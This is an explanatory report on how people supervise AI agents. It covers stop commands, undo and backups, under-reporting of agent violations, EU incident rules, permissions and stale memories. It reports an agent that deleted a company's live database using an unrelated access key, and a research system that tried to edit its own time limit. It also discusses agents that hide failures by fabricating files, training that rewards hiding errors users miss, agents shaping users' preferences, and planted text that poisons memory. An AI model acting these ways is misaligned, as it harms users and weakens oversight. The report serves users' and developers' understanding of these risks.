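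The agent had a stop command, but she had not typed it in the required form. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) reports that someone replied to her post that the single word "stop" would have ended the task. According to the release notes for OpenClaw (2026), version 2026.2.24-beta.1, which came out just after the incident, added stop phrases including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". It also accepts extra punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!", but the phrase still has to be the whole message.

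There is a sensible reason for that restriction, since someone who writes "stop archiving my sister's emails" wants to change the task, not end it. But a person in a hurry should not have to remember the right wording. A stop button that works outside the conversation avoids this problem, provided it also works from the user's phone.

An earlier safeguard, Yue's instruction to wait for her approval, had already failed. She explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the software condenses a long conversation because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The condensed version left out her instruction. Yan cites the case as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. A software rule that blocked every deletion until Yue approved it would not have depended on whether the model still had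 her instruction.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that the agent later apologised and said it had saved the instruction as a hard rule in its memory. Saving the rule may preserve its wording through the next compaction, but the model could still fail to follow it.

The account comes mostly from Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer said the incident might not be real. The release notes make that less likely, because they show that the developers added two of the phrases she had typed.

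An automatic limit is reliable only if the agent has no permission to change it. Passi and Singh describe an early test of The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI built in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

### A deletion too fast to interrupt

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026 before anyone could have intervened. It was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that the agent was working in a test version of the software when it had trouble logging in to a service. It decided to fix this by deleting a block of cloud storage. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used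 it to send a single command to Railway, the company hosting the data. The storage held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people arriving to collect their cars. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours.

Nobody noticed the deletion in time to intervene. Nobody at PocketOS received a request to confirm it, and a person watching the trace would have had nine seconds to find the command, understand it and respond. Stopping the agent after it had sent the command would probably not have prevented the deletion, because Railway's computers were already carrying it out. The agent did not stop to ask a question either. When the founder, Jer Crane, demanded an explanation, it wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying."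 Live Science cautions that a model can produce such a confession without understanding what it did, but the sequence of events shows that users cannot always rely on an agent to raise its own doubts.

The access key made the mistake much more damaging. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab explains that the company offers keys that work for only one project, but this one covered the whole account. He accepts that Railway's design did not make the choice clear and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

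PocketOS got its data back. Railway's first replies suggested that neither the database nor its backups could be recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), but three days after the deletion Railway's chief executive told Crane that the data had been restored. Railway keeps separate copies in case of disasters such as a fire or hardware failure. PocketOS had not arranged this protection and seems not to have known that it would help.

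To guard against accidental deletion, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing storage that a person deleted through its website. But when a program sent the same request, as the agent did, Railway erased the storage immediately. Another customer had lost storage that way on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to requests from programs, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

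### What undo, backups and delays can recover

If users interrupt an agent too late, they may still be able to restore an earlier version, recover a backup or cancel an action that has not yet taken effect. Each method works only if the means for it were set up before the mistake.

An undo function needs a record of how things were before the agent acted. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) showed in experiments with files, databases and web browsers that recovery depended on what the software had saved, what had changed since, and how the user tried to restore the earlier state. For example, if an agent rewrites a report in the morning and a colleague adds a page in the afternoon, restoring yesterday's version also removes the colleague's page.

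A tool's labels don't reliably show whether its actions can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. In the 481 cases where they could compare, 118 of their draft ratings (about a quarter) disagreed with ratings derived from the tools' own labels. Their ratings are uncertain too, since only 75 of the 148 ratings that an AI-assisted reviewer approved matched the draft. It is therefore safer to try an undo function on something unimportant before relying on it.

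After a user restores files that an agent deleted, the agent might continue working as though they were still missing. If the user also resets the agent's memory to before the deletion, it might repeat the mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both the files and the agent's working context to an earlier checkpoint but keeps information about the failed attempt.

Restoring a backup loses any changes made since the backup was created. If a company backs up its database at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the company loses 15 hours of work. Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which keeps a continuous log of changes so that a customer can return to the minute before the deletion. A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it along with the original. At PocketOS, the command also made the customer's ordinary backups appear unavailable, and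 Railway now delays their deletion too.

Backups also cover only some kinds of loss. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because the PocketOS agent had deleted the storage itself and Railway kept a snapshot for such cases.

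Delaying an agent's actions gives the user more time to cancel them. With a 48-hour delay, PocketOS would have had two days to cancel the deletion instead of nine seconds. But someone still has to notice the pending action before the delay ends. If an agent requests the deletion of a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody checks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the database will already have been deleted on Sunday evening. Delays are also unsuitable for urgent tasks, such as booking the last seat at a low price.

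Actions that affect other people are the hardest to reverse:

| What the agent did | What may help | What the user cannot get back |
|---|---|---|
| Archived an email | Moving it back to the inbox | Usually nothing |
| Overwrote a file | A saved earlier version | Changes made since that version |
| Deleted a database | A deletion delay or a separate backup | Records newer than the backup, and business lost during the outage |
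| Sent an email | Cancelling it during a sending delay | The recipient's ignorance of what it said |
| Bought a non-refundable ticket | An exception from the airline | The fare, if the airline refuses |
| Revealed a password | Changing the password | Anything someone copied while it worked |
| Revealed a medical record | Asking the recipient to delete it | Confidentiality |

Many of the remedies in the lower half of this table only limit the harm or compensate for it. A refund returns the money but not the seat on a sold-out flight, and a correction does not make people forget the first message. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it examined, and that even fewer systems could undo outside effects such as payments and deletions.

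Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls, or about one in 125, were irreversible. The rate probably varies with the type of work. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, while an agent that answers customers may send an email it can't take back in almost every task. The estimate also relies on Claude's judgement of each call, made without a full view of the customer's systems. An action that is reversible in principle may be permanent for a user who has no backup.

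The Lisbon traveller can use this difference to decide when to check the agent's work. She can let it sort her inbox while she does something else, as long as it can only archive messages and she checks the archive before her trip. She should check the ticket details before the agent pays, and read the message to the conference organisers before the agent sends it.

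## Do users notice violations and report them?

A user who can't undo what an agent did can still report it to someone who might prevent the next case. Reporting matters most for violations, which are actions that break the user's instructions, the permissions she set, the product's rules or the law. If enough users report the same fault, the developer could discover that it has affected hundreds of people, which a user can't see from her own agent alone. But most affected users probably don't report violations. On plausible assumptions, 200 violations produce about three reports, and even health professionals fail to report most harmful drug reactions.

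### What a useful report contains

Suppose the Lisbon traveller finds that her agent has forwarded her itinerary to an address she has never seen. If she reports only "your agent leaked my data", the developer learns little except that she is unhappy. An engineer needs to know what she asked for, what the agent did, what the trace shows and what harm followed.

Her instruction matters because another user might have wanted the agent to forward an itinerary. The trace shows which web page the agent read just before it sent the message, and that page may contain the hidden instruction that made the agent send it. The developer can use the harm (who received what, and whether she has since changed the booking) to judge how urgent the case is. Her permission settings and the time of the incident help an engineer reproduce it.

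Some of this evidence disappears quickly. An attacker can remove the hidden instruction from the page within hours, and the user may close the session without saving the trace. IMDA advises organisations to make sure nobody can delete records of an agent's failures, but a traveller at home has to keep her own copy. She may also hesitate to send it, because a trace of the agent's work in her inbox can contain other people's private messages. A form that automatically attached the relevant steps and let her remove personal details would spare her most of this effort.

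### Where a report can go

| Channel | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The product's feedback button or support desk | The developer can fix the fault for every user | A thumbs-down looks the same for a violation as for a dull answer |
| The employer's support desk or named contact | The employer can stop the agent and warn colleagues | The developer may never hear about it |
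| A public incident database | Researchers and other companies can spot patterns | Its editors can't order anyone to fix anything |
| A regulator | Officials can investigate, and sometimes impose fines | It can act only on breaches of the laws it enforces |

The user may not know which company to contact. When PocketOS lost its database, one company made the coding agent, another made the model and a third hosted the data. Each could have prevented the loss in a different way, and a report to one would not necessarily have reached the others.

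Employees should have an easier choice if their employer has prepared. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations define in advance what counts as an incident, how staff should report it and who can demand records from the supplier. Their definition of an incident covers unauthorised tool use and faulty methods as well as security breaches. The fruit-fly analysis would count as an incident, even though its answer passed the test.

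Public databases mostly cover cases that are already public. The OECD's monitor relies heavily on news coverage, and Summer Yue's deleted emails made the news partly because she worked on AI safety at Meta. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, also accepts submissions from anyone, which its editors review. But a traveller whose agent archived the wrong 40 messages is unlikely to look for a database where they can report the mistake.

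### The EU's rules on serious incidents

European law gives companies the main duty to report. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. Providers generally have 15 days after learning of an incident, but 10 if someone has died and two if the incident is among the most widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

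The threshold for a serious incident is high. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidance, lists death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. A recruitment agent that rejected applicants because of their ethnicity could meet this threshold, but an agent that booked a flight for the wrong week would not.

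These rules currently do little for users of agents. The European Union's 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk rules that Article 73 depends on until December 2027 at the earliest. They did not expressly postpone Article 73 itself, but its reporting duty has almost nothing to apply to until then. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, listed incident reporting among the delayed requirements when lawmakers agreed on the new dates. The Commission had not published its final guidance by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

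Once the duty takes effect, a company that builds a high-risk agent on its own model will usually report incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. The AI Office will pass the information to the national authority. This should bring together reports about one developer's agents, even when the incidents happen in different countries.

A separate duty in Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* points out that the draft guidance for high-risk systems does not cover these models, and the Commission issued a separate template for them in November 2025.

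The duty faced an early test after July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluation. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as that first test. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. No customer was supervising the agents in OpenAI's evaluation, but when faults appear only in customers' work, a developer may need users to tell it about them before it can report them.

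Article 85 of the AI Act also lets anyone who believes that someone has infringed the Act complain directly to the relevant authority. But an agent can ruin a trip without infringing the Act, and finding the right office may be difficult. The Future of Privacy Forum found that by late July 2026 only a limited number of EU countries had notified the Commission of their official contact point. The traveller might do better to complain about the forwarded itinerary to her data protection authority, which enforces a different law.

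### How 200 violations become three reports

A developer receives a useful report only if a user notices the violation, recognises it as the agent's doing, decides that reporting is worth the trouble and sends enough evidence. The success rates of these steps multiply, so moderate rates at each step can leave very few useful reports.

Suppose agents commit 200 violations and users notice 14% of them, or 28. That rate is about the share of planted dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. If 10% of the noticed violations lead to a useful report, the developer receives about three reports.

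The 10% is an assumption, not a measured rate for users of AI products, but it doesn't require anyone to be especially lazy. It could come from users correctly blaming the agent in 70% of the cases they notice, bothering to report 30% of those, and including enough evidence half the time:

200 × 0.14 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.50 ≈ 3

The traveller could fail at any of these steps. If the agent archives the hotel's message about a changed check-in time, she may never know it existed. If she arrives to a locked door, she may blame the hotel. If she finds the message in her archive, she has already solved her own problem, and a report would mostly help other people. If she reports it anyway, she may no longer have the trace that shows who moved the message.

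The number of reports depends heavily on how many violations users notice. The developer would receive about two reports at the 8.6% rate in Li and colleagues' experiment, and about 12 at the 59.6% rate in Yan's. But both groups were taking part in a study, and blocking an action in front of you is easier than discovering one that has already happened. Programmers missed most silent defects even when their task was to deliver correct code.

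A better reporting form can help only after a user has noticed a violation. Even if every user who noticed one sent a perfect report, the developer would receive only 28 reports. To learn about the other 172 violations, the developer would have to make violations easier to see or look for them itself.

Rare faults can go unreported. If each violation has a 1.4% chance of being reported, and users act independently, a fault that occurs 50 times has about a 49% chance of never being reported, and the developer could easily conclude that it doesn't exist.

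### What medicine has measured

Medicine has studied this problem for decades, because regulators rely partly on voluntary reports to find harmful effects that drug trials missed. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for adverse reactions, for example by monitoring patients in a hospital or general practice, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. The middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

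This figure reflects every step from reaction to report, since a doctor may have missed the reaction, blamed the illness instead of the drug, or recognised the cause and reported nothing. The comparable figure in the illustration is therefore the 1.4% of violations that reach the developer, not the 10% of noticed violations that users report. At medicine's median rate, 200 violations would produce 12 reports. Users of agents might do worse, because health professionals have training and an established place to send reports. They might also do better in some cases, because it is easier to connect a deleted folder with an agent than a rash with a pill.

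People did not reliably report even serious harm. In five general-practice studies that Hazell and Shakir examined, the median share of adverse drug reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median was 95% for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, describes 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin blisters and peels away, of which only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. At a single Australian centre, however, staff reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions. The studies counted different cases, so they don't show why the rates differed, but the Australian figure shows that low reporting isn't inevitable.

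Patients are a closer match for people who use agents at home. A review of 21 studies, covered in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*, found that patients were often unaware of the reporting systems or confused about how they worked. Those who did report often wanted to protect other patients. An agent's developer could appeal to the same motive by telling users what it had fixed because of their reports. In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) cite their earlier review, which found that professionals' knowledge and attitudes were also strongly related to under-reporting.

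### How aviation made reporting safer

American aviation made reporting easier by changing how people who reported were treated. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots but had no effective way to warn those at other airlines.

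Users of AI agents can face a similar gap. Another Railway customer had reported the same kind of deletion eleven days before PocketOS lost its database. Eleven days is little time to redesign a product, but a public warning might have led PocketOS to check its backups.

The US aviation regulator started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove identifying details before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involves a crime or an accident. By the late 2010s, pilots, controllers and others were sending NASA roughly 100,000 reports a year.

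The same fear could easily keep employees from reporting an agent's mistake. Someone whose agent emailed a client list to the wrong person may have clicked "Always allow" a week earlier, and her report would be evidence against her. An employer could promise not to discipline people for honest mistakes they report promptly, and could have someone other than their manager receive the reports. This would remove one reason not to report, but it wouldn't help with violations that nobody has noticed. Such a promise may also attract fewer reports from people who use an agent casually than from pilots, who know the rules they may have broken and have a licence to protect.

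### Why few reports do not mean few violations

The number of reports a company receives depends on how easily users can notice and report violations, as well as on how many its agent commits. Making violations easier to notice or report can therefore make a safer product look worse. Suppose one agent commits 200 violations and produces about three reports, as in the illustration. Another commits only 50, but its clear trace lets users notice half of them, and its simple reporting form leads them to report 30% of those. Its developer receives seven or eight reports, more than twice as many as the first.

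Reporting rates vary too much between types of harm for a standard multiplier to correct for underreporting. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug‐induced' disorders*, compared hospital records with reports to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects suspected drug reactions. Across 20 types of reaction, the number of reports ranged from zero to 130% of hospital cases. A figure above 100% means that the hospital records were incomplete too, or that the two sources counted different things. Users of AI agents will probably report a deleted folder far more often than a subtly biased summary, so ranking faults by number of reports would put the visible ones at the top.

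Trends are difficult to interpret for the same reason. Reports to the US regulator of serious drug reactions rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. The number of reports can't show whether drugs did more harm or people became more willing to report it. An agent's developer would face the same question if complaints doubled after the developer added a prominent "Report a violation" button.

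Vague or misleading reports can also falsely reassure people. The same work describes documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of reactions they reported to regulators. Any system in which a company reports on its own product, including the AI Act's, carries this risk, which is a good reason for investigators to see the original records as well as the company's account.

User reports are much better at revealing that a fault exists than at showing how common it is. One detailed account of an agent obeying a hidden instruction on a hotel's website is enough to justify an investigation. To estimate how often this happens, the developer would have to examine a random sample of sessions, including those in which nobody complained.

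### When approvals become training data

Unnoticed violations may also affect how future agents behave. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often they complete tasks and how often users disapprove. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop in which tired users approve actions without examining them, the developer treats the approvals as evidence of good work, and training favours whatever wins quick approval. Agents might then learn to write confident summaries, ask fewer questions or simplify plans so they are easy to skim, any of which would weaken the next user's review.

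In the illustration, users refuse 28 of 200 harmful actions and approve 172. A system that learned directly from those decisions would record 86% of the harmful actions as successes, and three written complaints would do little to offset them.

This result can arise without anyone intending it, whenever a developer measures approval but wants correct, carefully checked work. Mitchell and colleagues also see a more troubling possibility, that a model could learn which failures users tend to catch and hide the others. They cite research in which agents concealed that they couldn't complete a task, for instance by fabricating a file or substituting another source for one they couldn't open.

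The loop is a hypothesis about how training could go wrong, and the paper does not measure it in a product. Its strength depends on how much weight a developer gives to users' approvals. Coding agents can also learn from automated tests, and developers increasingly use feedback from other models. Mitchell and colleagues see that shift as another reason not to rely on human feedback to correct a model's faults. The shift could also weaken the loop by reducing how many tired users' approvals reach the training data, though the other models may have blind spots of their own.

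A developer can test for the problem by comparing approvals with an independent check of the same actions, and the agent's summaries with the raw logs. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue. If approval rates rise while the independent check finds as many errors as before, the agent has become better at getting approved, and the developer should stop treating those approvals as evidence of better work.

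## Do instructions, permissions and preferences stay current?

Instructions, permissions and memories generally stay in place until someone changes them, and users seldom do. The duty to keep them current covers what the user wants, what the agent may do, and what the agent remembers about her. These go out of date separately. For example, a traveller who decides to spend less on flights has changed what she wants, but the agent still has permission to buy expensive ones and may still remember her old budget.

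### One spending limit over a year

Suppose the Lisbon traveller writes a standing rule in January that lets the agent make any travel purchase under $300 without asking. She has connected it to one airline and one hotel site, her employer reimburses her trips, and the rule saves her from having to approve every night's accommodation.

In April she changes jobs. Her new employer reimburses only trips that a manager has approved, so she would want the agent to ask before it books anything for work. In July her rent goes up, and $300 becomes a lot of money for her. In September she connects a shopping app that sells luggage, insurance and airport transfers, and "travel purchase" now covers thousands of products from sellers she has never heard of. In November the agent books her usual hotel in Chicago, which is next to her former employer's head office.

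She has not changed the rule, and every purchase has complied with it, so nothing leads her to review it. The limit was always weaker than it seemed because it applies to each purchase separately, so five purchases of $290 can total $1,450 without triggering a prompt.

A rule can also become too strict. If she got a pay rise and flew more often, the agent would keep interrupting her about fares she always approves, and she might eventually click "Always allow".

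New tools cause a further problem, because a rule about spending works only if the software correctly identifies which tools spend money. Yan built a program in which a language model sorts tools by their names and descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4% of the rest. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rates might be lower in ordinary use.

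### When people write their own rules

Standing rules are meant to save users from answering the same question repeatedly. In August 2026, Yan tested whether they also give better protection against overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user asked for. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of travel preparations. Eleven of its 18 actions were part of the task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

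One group approved or denied every action. Another had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
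|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but the time saved was small enough to be due to chance.

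Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreaching actions they faced, their rules automatically blocked 31, let 15 run and prompted participants to decide on the other 199. Participants approved 133 of these, which made up most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

Yan explains this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to it. Someone who chooses "ask" for deletions wants to be consulted but hasn't yet decided whether to allow the next one, while someone who chooses "never" has. In the simulation, every attempt to read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without hindering the task. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", which was reasonable because they didn't know what the agent would try to read. Even people with firm views did not always stick to them. In 56 cases,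 participants received a prompt about an action similar to one they had answered "never" to before the day began, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

People who had written rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% among those who approved everything individually. Selection may explain part of this gap, because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so received fewer prompts. But it can't explain why the people with rules blocked less overall, since that total includes everything their "never" rules stopped. They may have assumed their rules had already dealt with the serious cases, but the experiment did not test this.

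Yan's definition of overreach also includes actions that many users would welcome. Most people in all three groups approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, even though the call was not part of the task. When that action is excluded, participants with standing rules still approved 61% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 32% for participants who were asked to approve each action.

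Participants had no real money or data at stake, and the four broad categories gave them little chance to write a precise rule. The three designs differed in several ways, so the results do not isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, although the original sample gave a similar result. The agent applied the rules only minutes after participants wrote them, so the study does not show how well they would have worked a year later. A user might not notice if the rules stopped working, since participants felt about equally in control in all three groups.

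### How permissions widen

Yan's participants rarely gave up the right to decide, but many users of coding agents do. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run whatever code the agent writes. A developer who allows Python so that a test script will run has also allowed the agent to write and run a program that deletes the folder. It is not entirely clear from Anthropic's wording whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one, or only of users with rules, in which case about half did.

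62% of users had at some point switched off all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Those sessions could come disproportionately from a few heavy users, and some may have run in a sandbox where the agent could do little damage. The figures don't show how many users later removed a "don't ask again" rule.

Permissions tend to widen because they are easier to grant than to withdraw. A user grants one with a single click when a prompt is holding up her work. To withdraw it, she has to remember that it exists and find the right settings page, usually when nothing has gone wrong to remind her. Claude Code's automatic mode reduces the risk by ignoring the broadest allow-rules, but it leaves them in the settings file. They apply again when she switches to another mode, even if she wrote them months earlier and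 has forgotten them.

Some products make permissions hard to withdraw. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork in May and June 2026, they could not revoke its access to a folder from within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and regained their access when reopened. The only permanent fixes they found were to use the computer's own security settings, where available, or to uninstall the app. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals for handling user permissions. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions.

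### What phones and social networks showed

Users of earlier technologies often left permissions unchanged or didn't understand them. In 2005, Gross and Acquisti studied the Facebook profiles of more than 4,000 Carnegie Mellon students and found that very few had changed the site's permissive privacy settings. Android phones later asked users to accept all of an app's permissions when they installed it. Felt and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions screen, and 3% of those surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

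Even with close attention at installation, people could not have expressed their preferences in a single answer, because those preferences depended on the situation. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera and colleagues recorded how apps on 36 people's phones used their permissions over a week, then asked the owners about particular cases. At least 80% of the owners would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third. Someone may be happy for a map to use her location while she is driving but not while the phone is in her pocket at a clinic.

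An agent's permissions depend on context even more, since the agent can combine them in ways no one anticipated. For example, the traveller might let it read her calendar to avoid clashes, and let it email the conference organisers about her arrival. This does not mean she has agreed to let it tell the organisers that she is leaving early for a medical appointment.

### When the instructions are older than the work

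Software projects provide unusually good evidence of how instructions age, because developers keep instructions for coding agents in files with a full history of changes. An agent reads the file at the start of each session to learn the project's conventions. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of these files had never changed after their first version. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) likewise found that 74% of 6,145 files had no more than two saved versions. A file that nobody has edited may still be accurate, especially if it is new, so these numbers are a better measure of how often developers neglect the files than of how often the files are wrong.

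In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an automatic checker on the instruction files of 356 public projects. It flagged 23.0% of the projects for referring to at least one piece of code that no longer existed. Half of the flagged projects had only one such reference. When Treude and Baltes inspected 50 of the flagged references, 32 were out of date. The checker also missed any reference developers added after the first version, so the true share could be higher or lower.

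Xu and Wu tested what agents do with an outdated instruction file. They built 40 small projects in which the file prescribed one convention, such as a way of recording messages, and the existing code followed another. They asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI to add a feature. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually obeyed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

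Xu and Wu attribute this to a security measure. Developers train models to give a user's instructions priority over text the agent finds while working, which helps protect against prompt injection. The instruction file counts as an instruction and the code as found text, so the file takes priority. The same ranking could affect the traveller. If she told the agent to book flights from Newark and has since moved to Boston, the agent may give the old instruction more weight than the new address in her calendar.

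The tested remedy was a one-sentence instruction in the user's own settings to follow existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting old files. But in every project tested, the documentation was outdated and the code was current. If a team had just adopted a new convention and not yet updated its code, an agent following the same instruction would keep using the old convention.

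### What the agent remembers

Users write their own instruction files, but the agent writes most of its memories, and users are unlikely to correct entries they don't know exist. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96% of memory entries in the records examined without any detectable request from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 95.36%, in 7,051 memory updates.

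An old memory can also become wrong without anyone contradicting it. Suppose a user mentions that she cycles to work, then months later asks for advice about a broken leg. The assistant should stop planning her commute by bicycle, although she never said she had stopped cycling. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 such cases. For each one, they asked directly whether the old fact still held, asked a second question worded as if it did, and made an ordinary request whose answer depended on noticing the change.

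The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. When new information replaced an old fact of the same kind, such as a change of city, it identified the change 92% of the time if asked directly. When the question assumed that the old fact was still true, it rejected that assumption only 30% of the time. In cases like the cycling one, where the model has to infer that a change in one fact makes another out of date, those figures fell to 69% and 14%. Newer models may do better, but this weakness matters for supervision because a user who has forgotten about a change will ask questions that assume nothing has changed.

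A wrong memory can have a large effect on what an agent buys. In the shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), stating a preference in the user's profile sharply changed the agent's choices. When the profile prioritized price, for instance, price dominated and other considerations largely stopped mattering. An agent that still remembers "cheapest option" from a year when money was tight may keep booking flights with two connections long after the traveller would pay to avoid them.

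Asking an agent to forget something is unreliable. *HEAMS* (November 2026) tested several memory systems with 100 requests to delete a memory and 164 to change one, and reports that these requests usually failed. The systems also gave incomplete or inaccurate accounts of what they had stored. The results depend partly on how the researchers set up the systems, but they are a good reason to check the memory page in a product's settings instead of relying on what the agent says.

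Some false memories come from other people. In an example from *CAPTURE* (2026), the agent reads a sentence saying that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, or may want brevity only for certain meetings. But an attacker who controls a web page or shared document that the agent reads could also have planted the sentence.

### When the agent changes what the user wants

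Users' preferences also change during a task, as they did for participants in the Microsoft studies who revised their requests after seeing what was available. The agent chooses what to show users, so it can influence the preferences it is supposed to follow.

Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. Researchers often model an AI system as choosing actions to maximise a reward, a number that represents how good each result is for the user. The standard model keeps the reward function fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead let the function depend on the user's current preferences, θ. They write it as R_θ(s, a, s′), the value of moving from situation s to situation s′ through action a. Both time and the agent's actions can change θ, so the same event can have one value for the user in January and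 another in December.

Suppose an upgrade to business class costs $400, and in January the traveller thinks the comfort is worth $100. Buying it would leave her $300 worse off. The agent keeps suggesting upgrades, she accepts a few, and by December she values the comfort at $500, so that the same purchase leaves her $100 better off. Whether the agent has served her well depends on which preferences count:

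- **Her December preferences:** the agent does well by cultivating an expensive taste and then satisfying it.
- **Her January preferences:** the agent has no reason to cultivate the taste, but it would also refuse upgrades if she had developed a bad back in the meantime.
- **Both:** the agent may do only what she would approve of at either time, which rules out much of the help she might want.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it means for a system to serve a user whose preferences change. They found that every definition either could allow undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. They also showed that existing training methods can reward a system for influencing users in questionable ways. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not measure how often this happens.

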